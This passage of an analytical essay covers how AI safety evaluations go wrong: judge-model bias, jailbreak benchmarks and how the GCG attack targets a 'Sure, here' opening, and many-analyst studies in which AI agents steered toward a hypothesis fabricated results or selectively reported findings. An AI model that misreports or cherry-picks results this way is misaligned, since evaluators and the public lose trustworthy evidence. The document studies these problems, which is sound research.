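Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which of the 12 prompts was most accurate. The third wording may have caught real harms that the others missed, or it may have flagged harmless responses. Agreement between the prompts would not have shown that they were accurate, since they could all share the same mistake.

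Human labels could show which of two prompts is more accurate, and an evaluator would not need many of them. The most lenient and the strictest prompt must disagree on roughly 90 of DeepSeek's responses, or more if the lenient prompt labelled some responses harmful that the strict one did not. Suppose the strict prompt labelled 90 responses harmful, the lenient prompt labelled them harmless, and people found 60 of them harmful. The strict prompt would be right 60 times and the lenient one 30 times. Responses that both prompts labelled the same way don't affect this comparison, but the evaluator would also need human labels for a random sample of them to estimate DeepSeek's true harmful rate.

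For copyright, the annotators would first have to agree on what counts as harm. They could reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, because that is a policy question.

Beyer and colleagues re-examined a comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and report that human labels changed the conclusion. Reading the results off a published graph, they estimated that the automated judge had passed 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers had passed 92% and 90%, a difference that was not significant (p ≈ 0.38).

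The judge was too strict with both models, understating Claude's safety by 11.1 percentage points and o1's by 4.5. An equal error would have left the gap between them unchanged. Evaluators therefore need to check the judge against human labels separately for each model. Beyer and colleagues accept the original study's main finding because that study also used larger internal test sets.

### Noise at each stage of the pipeline

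Beyer and colleagues also measured the error introduced by choices made before the judge scores responses, starting with the size of the test set. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

A small test set also weakened the comparison of o1 and Claude. The original study claimed that o1 was better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The public test of the second claim was XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about stabbing a balloon. Reading the graph the same way gives 232 correct responses for o1 and 222 for Claude, which is not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.12).

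The next stage is the attack. GCG, a common automated attack, searches for a string of characters that makes the model begin its answer with a set phrase such as "Sure, here". Llama 2 starts each response with a whitespace token. GCG succeeded on 91% of prompts within 250 steps when Beyer and colleagues accounted for this token, but on only 63% when they left it out. An evaluator using the faulty version would see no error message and conclude that the model was safer than it is.

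The set phrase, "Sure, here", is another source of bias. Models that naturally begin their answers in other ways are harder to push towards it, so they can look more robust than they are. In a small check with a harmless request, the phrase was much less likely for some models than for others, and especially unlikely for several safety-trained versions.

Beyer and colleagues tested the scoring stage by running 10 attacks on 25 models and scoring more than 5 million responses with two popular judges, one from HarmBench and one from StrongREJECT. The HarmBench judge gave higher success rates, but the gap varied by model and attack, reaching 24 percentage points for some models and 25 for some attacks. The gap differed clearly even among four models built from the same Mistral base model. A fixed correction to the HarmBench scores would therefore not make the two sets of scores comparable.

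The experiment left out HarmBench's copyright requests, the category that drove Zhang's results, so judges disagree on other categories too. The gaps between judges were probably wider because the StrongREJECT judge uses a stricter definition of a successful attack, and because each attack had many attempts, which gave a judge's false positives more chances to count.

### The safety institutes' joint tests

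In late 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) each tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same examples. But the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

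The original scores from Singapore and the US differed by 6.5 percentage points, far more than the US institute's stated uncertainty of 0.5 points, which did not account for parsing errors. The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and found that the gap came from differences in output parsing and response length limits. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. An evaluator can fix a parsing error by re-analysing the stored text, but has to generate a new response if the length limit cut off the old one before the answer.

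GSM8K measures capability, but safety evaluations depend on the same kind of software. A refusal the program cannot parse, or a harmful answer cut off by the length limit, can distort a safety score in the same way. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes a section on debugging evaluations in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

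A later exercise, described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), compared an LLM judge's safety evaluations with those of human annotators in ten languages. The paper reports results for two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six languages: 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, and between 6.7% and 8.9% in Farsi, French and Korean.

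Most often, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning. These errors push the score in the same direction, so they do not average out over a large test set. They also matter for the exercise's comparison between languages. Safety rates in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of the English rates, and a judge that is more lenient in Japanese than in English could hide much of such a gap.

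The human labels had weaknesses too. Most languages had few annotators, who sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again. After feedback on the ten-language exercise, the next exercise kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet so that they would not influence the annotators. If annotators in the ten-language exercise leaned towards the judge's verdicts, the true disagreement was higher than these figures.

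The next exercise tested agents, which can call tools as well as write text. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and a second judge on 23% to 41%. Agents do give a judge more to get wrong, but the judges, models and tasks all differed from those in the earlier exercise, so the increase only suggests that agents are harder to judge. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Humans counted this as partial compliance, while some judges counted it as safe because the agent had not finished.

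The two judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but in Mandarin Chinese both judges were stricter than the annotators. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a judge is biased in the same direction in every language.

### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

A wrong label matters most when it changes a conclusion. Using 18 models and 37 labelling tasks, Baumann and colleagues showed how easily a search can produce false positives. They also measured several kinds of error that arise without any search. The table compares GPT-4o, which had the lowest overall risk of error, with the smallest Llama model and random labels.

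| Error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Finds a significant difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |

Random labels produced fewer false positives than GPT-4o did. Random errors mostly obscure differences between two groups, whereas systematic errors can create them. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, it misestimated the size by 41% on average.

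The overall risk of a wrong conclusion, which gives equal weight to cases with and without a true difference, was 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for the smallest models. Newer models may do better, but the gains from size were shrinking. Moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk only from 37% to 32%.

On one task, a model scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure (F1) but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. False positives were most common, reaching nearly 70%, where the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05. The gap between models A and B is in this region, with p-values from 0.03 to 0.17 depending on how parse failures are treated.

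Baumann and colleagues found that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their statistical model explained. This result seems to conflict with Zhang's because the two studies measured different things. Baumann and colleagues looked at whether a prompt included examples and how detailed it was. Zhang's deliberate changes also had modest effects, and the supposedly equivalent rewordings moved the scores most. Neither result gives an evaluator a rule for choosing a good prompt in advance.

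Using only 100 human labels kept the false positive rate to around 10%. Filling in the rest of the dataset with uncorrected model labels raised it to between 30% and 38%. Statistical corrections for the model's bias lowered it to about 5% in the best case, but increased the share of true differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours human labels, because the full set of human labels also served as the truth. Still, a small human sample is a useful check on a judge's result, especially when the p-value is close to the significance threshold.

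The instability also makes false results hard to reproduce with another model. In a preregistered test, Thomas and colleagues took seven configurations that had produced a false effect with one model and ran them on the next eligible model released. Six no longer produced the effect.

### What a factorial experiment can attribute

A *factorial* experiment tries every combination of the chosen settings, as Zhang did with the 12 prompts. The researcher can attribute a change in the score to the setting that changed, because everything else stays the same. This is rarely possible with stored scores from separate evaluations, because several settings usually differ at once.

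For example, the US institute measured a score of 82.7 on SQuAD2.0, a reading test, and the UK institute measured 73.3. The US institute, unlike the UK institute, had asked for step-by-step reasoning and written more detailed instructions. Re-analysing the two scores can't show how much of the 9.4-point gap came from each change. To find out, the institutes would have to run the test with each change on its own.

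A second experiment by Zhang used three judge models, but no two shared a prompt, so its scores alone cannot show which judge was strictest. GLM-5 flagged the most responses, 14.2%, compared with 8.6% for MiniMax M2 and 7.9% for Sonnet. But GLM-5 had received all the prompts in the third wording, and Sonnet had flagged 17.0% of responses with those same prompts in the first experiment. GLM-5 was therefore more lenient than Sonnet when both were given the same instructions.

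A factorial design can also detect interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on another. Asking for an overall assessment instead of a claim-by-claim one raised the average harmful rate by 5.3 pp with the first wording but by only 1.1 pp with the third. The effect also depended on the model being judged. Overall assessment raised DeepSeek's rate from about 23% to 30% but lowered MiniMax's from 2.8% to 0.4%. Interactions with the model being judged matter most for a claim that one model is safer than another, because they change the gap between models.

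Changing one setting at a time takes fewer runs than testing combinations, but it misses most interactions between settings. Seah and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in which institutes separately varied an agent's prompt, tools, token limit and sampling temperature (the randomness of its output). Most changes had little effect on the success rate. Higher temperatures made one model worse and hardly affected the other, a difference the institutes could see because they ran both models at each temperature. But they did not change the prompt and tools together, so they could not tell whether losing a tool would matter more under a different prompt.

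The institutes could answer one of their questions just by re-analysing existing runs. They took runs with limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens and calculated the success rate under smaller limits by counting a run as a failure if it had needed more tokens than the smaller limit. This method does not work for larger limits, because nobody knows what a stopped agent would have done next.

A full comparison of judges would be fairly easy to run because it could reuse Zhang's stored responses from the six models. Giving all 12 prompts to all three judges would take about 86,400 judgments, 50% more than the two experiments used together.

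## Many analysts, human and AI, on one dataset

A *many-analyst study* gives several analysts the same data and question and lets each choose how to answer. Zhang and the safety institutes, by contrast, chose which settings to vary themselves. Early many-analyst studies recruited human teams. More recent ones use AI agents that write and run their own analysis code, which makes thousands of analyses feasible.

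### Disagreement among human analysts

In the best-known study, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they are, and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026, *ForkSCOPE*).

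Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams use the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organizers later coded the teams' choices, but Balaji and colleagues point out that the coded choices left 95.2% of the variance in the results unexplained.

Organizers may pick questions on which they expect analysts to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026) gives a more typical picture because it used a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five people re-analysed one claim from each study. Of the 504 re-analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no clear effect and 2% found the opposite. For 34 of the 100 claims, all the analysts agreed with the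 original conclusion. If every re-analysis had independently agreed with probability 0.74, five analysts would all have agreed for only about 22% of claims, so some claims are probably much more robust than others.

Agreement was no higher in studies with larger samples or among analysts who rated their own expertise highly. It was 13 percentage points higher for experiments than for observational studies. A comparison of two models on the same prompts resembles an experiment, so analysts may disagree about it less than they would about survey data.

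### Telling AI analysts what to find

Bertran and colleagues built AI analysts from four language models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. Each analyst received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but chose how to clean the data, which control variables to include and which statistical model to fit. One dataset was the soccer data. Another was a US election survey, used to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy positions that better fit their political labels. The third came from METR's randomized trial of AI coding assistance, used to test whether assistance slows programmers.

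Each analyst's prompt included one of five personas. A separate AI auditor then read the full transcript of each run and rejected runs with invented results, the wrong estimate or other serious faults.

| Persona | Instruction | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
| Standard | None | 23% |
| Positive | Expect the hypothesis to be true | 22% |
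| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | Maximize the support, by whatever means | 57% |

Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed the audit. The share that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one, by 34 percentage points for the election survey and 66 for METR's trial. Most of this difference came from the instruction to search, since the negative and positive personas differed only modestly. The audit narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. Readers of a published evaluation would probably catch less than the auditor did, because they see only the final report.

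Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving AI agents a belief can be enough to change the results they report. They told some agents to favour tougher immigration laws and others to favour looser ones, then asked all of them to analyse the immigration survey rigorously. Every agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 to report. The anti-immigration agents tended to report that immigration reduces support for welfare, and the pro-immigration agents tended to report that it increases support. On average, the two groups' estimates of how much support changes with each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population differed by 2.0 percentage points. The gap between anti-immigration and pro-immigration human teams was 2.8 points.

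The two groups' results were almost the same in the first round. They diverged as the agents saw results and decided what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose which analysis to report. For instance, two agents got nearly identical negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting them and added controls. Either response is defensible, which makes Gelman and Loken's forking paths hard for analysts to notice in their own work.

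Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real link with welfare attitudes. A gap of 0.8 percentage points remained, two-fifths of the gap in the real data. Few reports had obvious faults. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports across four research questions, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. But the human reviewers often disagreed with each other, so a pass is only moderate evidence of quality.

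One likely reason beliefs mattered more here than in the study by Bertran and colleagues is that Miao's agents had to fit 100 specifications and received a reminder of their perspective before every round. A developer would recreate those conditions by having an agent try many analyses of the safety of the developer's own model and mentioning the hoped-for result in the prompt.

Steering can also change the conclusion while barely changing the estimates. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues ran the coding agents Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the immigration question. Stated beliefs made no meaningful difference to the estimates or verdicts. But when the prompt told Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs declaring support rose from 10% to 90%, according to a later version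 of the paper, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026). Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, and the same prompt had little effect on Codex. An evaluator can guard against this failure by fixing a rule that turns estimates into a verdict and applying it without the agent's help.

### Where the spread comes from

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for one US stock-market fund. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed. For three of them, a single choice explained most of the variance between agents:

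| Hypothesis about | Most influential choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Dollars or number of shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread | Logarithm or raw value | 88% |
| Price impact | Type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility | Logarithm or raw value | 21% |
| Market efficiency | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Realized spread | How to weight trades | 14% |

Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6% a year. Both results are right because the fund's price rose over the decade, so more money changed hands even though fewer shares did. The hypothesis did not specify whether to measure volume in dollars or shares, just as "harmful rate" does not specify how to treat parse failures.

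After the agents reviewed one another's work, 42% of them changed a measure, but the spread of estimates hardly changed. Gao and Xiao then showed them the five top-rated reports. Within the groups of agents whose measures converged, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but the overall spread rose for some hypotheses and fell for others. Imitation seems to explain much of the movement. Among agents measuring volume, 87% of those using dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents that have seen each other's answers is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct.

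Studies like these usually classify the analysts' choices using a list written by the researchers, which can miss choices they didn't expect. ForkSCOPE works from the analysts' code instead. A language model marks each passage of a script that implements an analytical decision, links it to any sentence in the report that mentions it, and merges decisions that do the same thing. It then identifies *forks*, which are groups of options that a single analysis could not combine, such as two ways of handling the same missing values.

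Balaji and colleagues applied this to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' soccer analyses and the scripts of 19 human teams. They found 3,946 decisions at 317 forks. Most forks came up in only a few analyses, and only 17 were both common and contested. Between 7% and 9% of decisions were in the code but not in the report, and 60% of the most common forks had no counterpart in the list Bertran and colleagues used.

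How analysts calculated standard errors was the strongest predictor of whether they declared the hypothesis supported. But a model using 36 such choices, recovered from the analysts' code, predicted only 29% of the variation in verdicts and 8% of the variation in the logarithm of the odds ratio in analyses it had not been fitted to. Balaji and colleagues did not assign the choices at random, so a choice that predicts the verdict may only accompany the one that caused it.

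ForkSCOPE's map also depends on a language model's judgment. Repeated runs on identical input produced between 281 and 317 forks, and replacing one reader model with another roughly doubled the share of unreported decisions. The frequently used forks were more stable. All 40 forks reached by more than ten analyses reappeared when Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the map from scratch.

Like ForkSCOPE, a study by Alizadeh and colleagues supports publishing code. They asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from an earlier immigration study. Both agents reproduced them when given the original code. With only the written methods, the agents matched the sign and significance of most coefficients but reproduced about 1% or fewer exactly. The text left out details such as how to treat missing answers about income, so the agents had to guess.

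### The agentic bootstrap

The *agentic bootstrap* of Miao and colleagues has AI agents produce many analyses of one fixed dataset, whereas an ordinary bootstrap repeats one analysis on new samples of the data. Some agents are given opposing beliefs and others none, and the program logs every specification they fit, including those they would not have reported. A reviewer model removes analyses with serious errors, and the rest form a reference distribution.

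A reported result t₀, such as an estimate or a z statistic, then receives an *m-value*:

m = 2 × min{share of analyses with results ≤ t₀, share with results ≥ t₀}

An m-value of 0.04 means that 2% of the agents' analyses gave a result at least as extreme in the same direction. Unlike a p-value, an m-value compares the result only with other analyses of the same data.

For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed review. About 71% of the estimates were negative. The central 95% of the z statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so an analyst could have reported a significant effect in either direction. The central 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as a typical analysis's own confidence interval. The whole exercise cost about $100.

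Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from human teams. If the humans had chosen analyses as the agents did, 5% of these specifications would have had m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

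That may be part of it, but the agents' habits could also explain the excess. About 20% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that no agent tried. The 42 teams submitted 897 specifications, about 21 each, rather than each disclosing a single favourite. A result can be in the tail because its author searched for it or knew a method that the agents rarely use.

Comparing models A and B shows how much the m-value depends on the agents. Suppose 100 agents compare the two models, and only two count parse failures as harmful. The other 98 get smaller differences, so the 5.0 pp gap has an m-value of 0.04 and looks like an outlier. If the agents used a different language model and 40 of them counted the failures as harmful, the m-value would be 0.80, even though the responses and the case for counting parse failures would be the same.

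### Why a share of agents is not an error rate

A random sample needs a defined population and a known chance of selecting each member. Nobody has a list of all reasonable specifications or a defensible probability for each. How often AI agents choose a specification depends on their training and prompts, and it varies between models. In Gao and Xiao's study, 87% of the agents running Sonnet 4.6 measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, while every agent running Opus 4.6 used variance ratios. Autocorrelation was the more common measure overall only because the researchers ran twice as many Sonnet agents.

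Changing the vendor can also change the majority. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 chose share volume, but in a follow-up 34 of 35 Codex agents chose it. Pooling the two groups would raise support for share volume from 40% to a slim majority of 51% (94 of 185). Combining several vendors' models gives a wider range of analyses, but someone still has to decide how many agents to use from each vendor.

Nor do agents cover everything that people would try. All 150 agents in the main experiment estimated trends by ordinary regression, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen, although the wording of the instructions may be partly responsible. On the immigration question, Alizadeh and colleagues compared their agents with 20 of the original human teams. The last three columns weight every team or run equally:

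| Analysts | Models fitted | Significant negative | Not significant | Significant positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human teams | 342 | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 Codex runs | 359 | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% |
| 20 Claude Code runs | 1,058 | 19.3% | 76.8% | 3.8% |

Claude Code fitted three times as many models as the human teams but found far fewer significant positive effects, and fitting more models did not bring its results closer to theirs.

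Even a perfect sample of specifications would not provide a false-positive rate, because all the agents analyse the same data and 20 of them can find the same accidental difference between A and B. A multi-path search at least has a significance level to limit chance findings, but nothing in an agent's prompt sets an equivalent rate.

The m-value does not fill this gap. It is calibrated so that a result drawn at random from the reference distribution has a 5% chance of an m-value below 0.05, whether or not the effect exists. A false result caused by a biased judge can therefore be in the middle of the distribution and have a reassuringly high m-value.

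An evaluator could measure the false-positive rate by giving the agents data with no true difference. For A and B, the evaluator could generate such data with the random swaps from the joint test, then count how often an agent still reports that one model is safer. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, proposes a related check that perturbs the data to see whether an agent can tell signal from noise. Miao's shuffled dataset showed that beliefs can create a gap without a real effect, but estimating an error rate takes many shuffles.

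A run by Miao's agents cost about $1.68, so 200 runs on separately shuffled copies of the data would cost around $340. That would be enough to measure a 5% rate to within about three percentage points. The result would apply only to the model, prompt and kind of data used. It would not reveal a biased judge, because random swaps spread the judge's errors evenly over both models.

### Cheap checks and cheap searches

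Read optimistically, these studies suggest that robustness checks can become routine. Gao and Xiao had agents list the choices in ten published papers, screen out invalid options and run 1,755 specifications, for $28 to $96 per paper. The share of specifications that preserved both the sign and the significance of a main finding ranged from 0% to 78%. In five papers, the original data contradicted an explicit statement about robustness or a diagnostic check.

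Such checks are useful for finding fragile choices but less reliable as overall judgments of a paper. When Gao and Xiao repeated the exercise with another vendor's model, it reached the same overall judgment on six of the ten papers. For one paper, the share of supportive specifications rose from 10% to 46% because the second model omitted a control that the first had included in every specification. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that ten papers are too few to estimate how often their method raises a false alarm.

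A narrower use of AI analysts avoids some of these problems. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written specification from one human team that had analyzed the soccer data, and let them fill in missing details or depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around the team's original result, which suggests that the unstated choices mattered little. Before collecting any data, a safety evaluator could test a draft analysis plan the same way on made-up records and make the plan more specific wherever the AI analysts disagree.

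Searching for a convenient result may have become just as cheap. For about $34, a developer could run 20 of Miao's agents, obtain roughly 2,000 specifications, and publish the one that makes its model look safest. A reviewer who saw only that report might find nothing wrong with it. Logging every run helps if someone other than the developer controls the log, but the developer can still search elsewhere first and start the official log afterwards.

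The pessimistic reading seems stronger wherever only the developer holds the data. The developer can search through analyses using its own records, but nobody else can check the result independently without access to them. If the developer releases the prompt-level responses and scores, its critics can run as many analyses as it can, at the same low price. If it publishes only a summary, cheaper analysis mostly helps the developer.

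None of these studies gave its analysts the results of a safety evaluation. METR's coding trial comes closest, but it measures how long programmers take, not how often a model causes harm. Miao and colleagues suggest extending the agentic bootstrap to AI evaluations, where the choice of benchmark and metric would also vary. A first study on safety data could give human teams and agents from several vendors the same stored responses, including several judges' labels and the parse failures. Including shuffled copies of the data, without telling analysts which copies were shuffled, would make it possible to measure false positives as well as disagreement.
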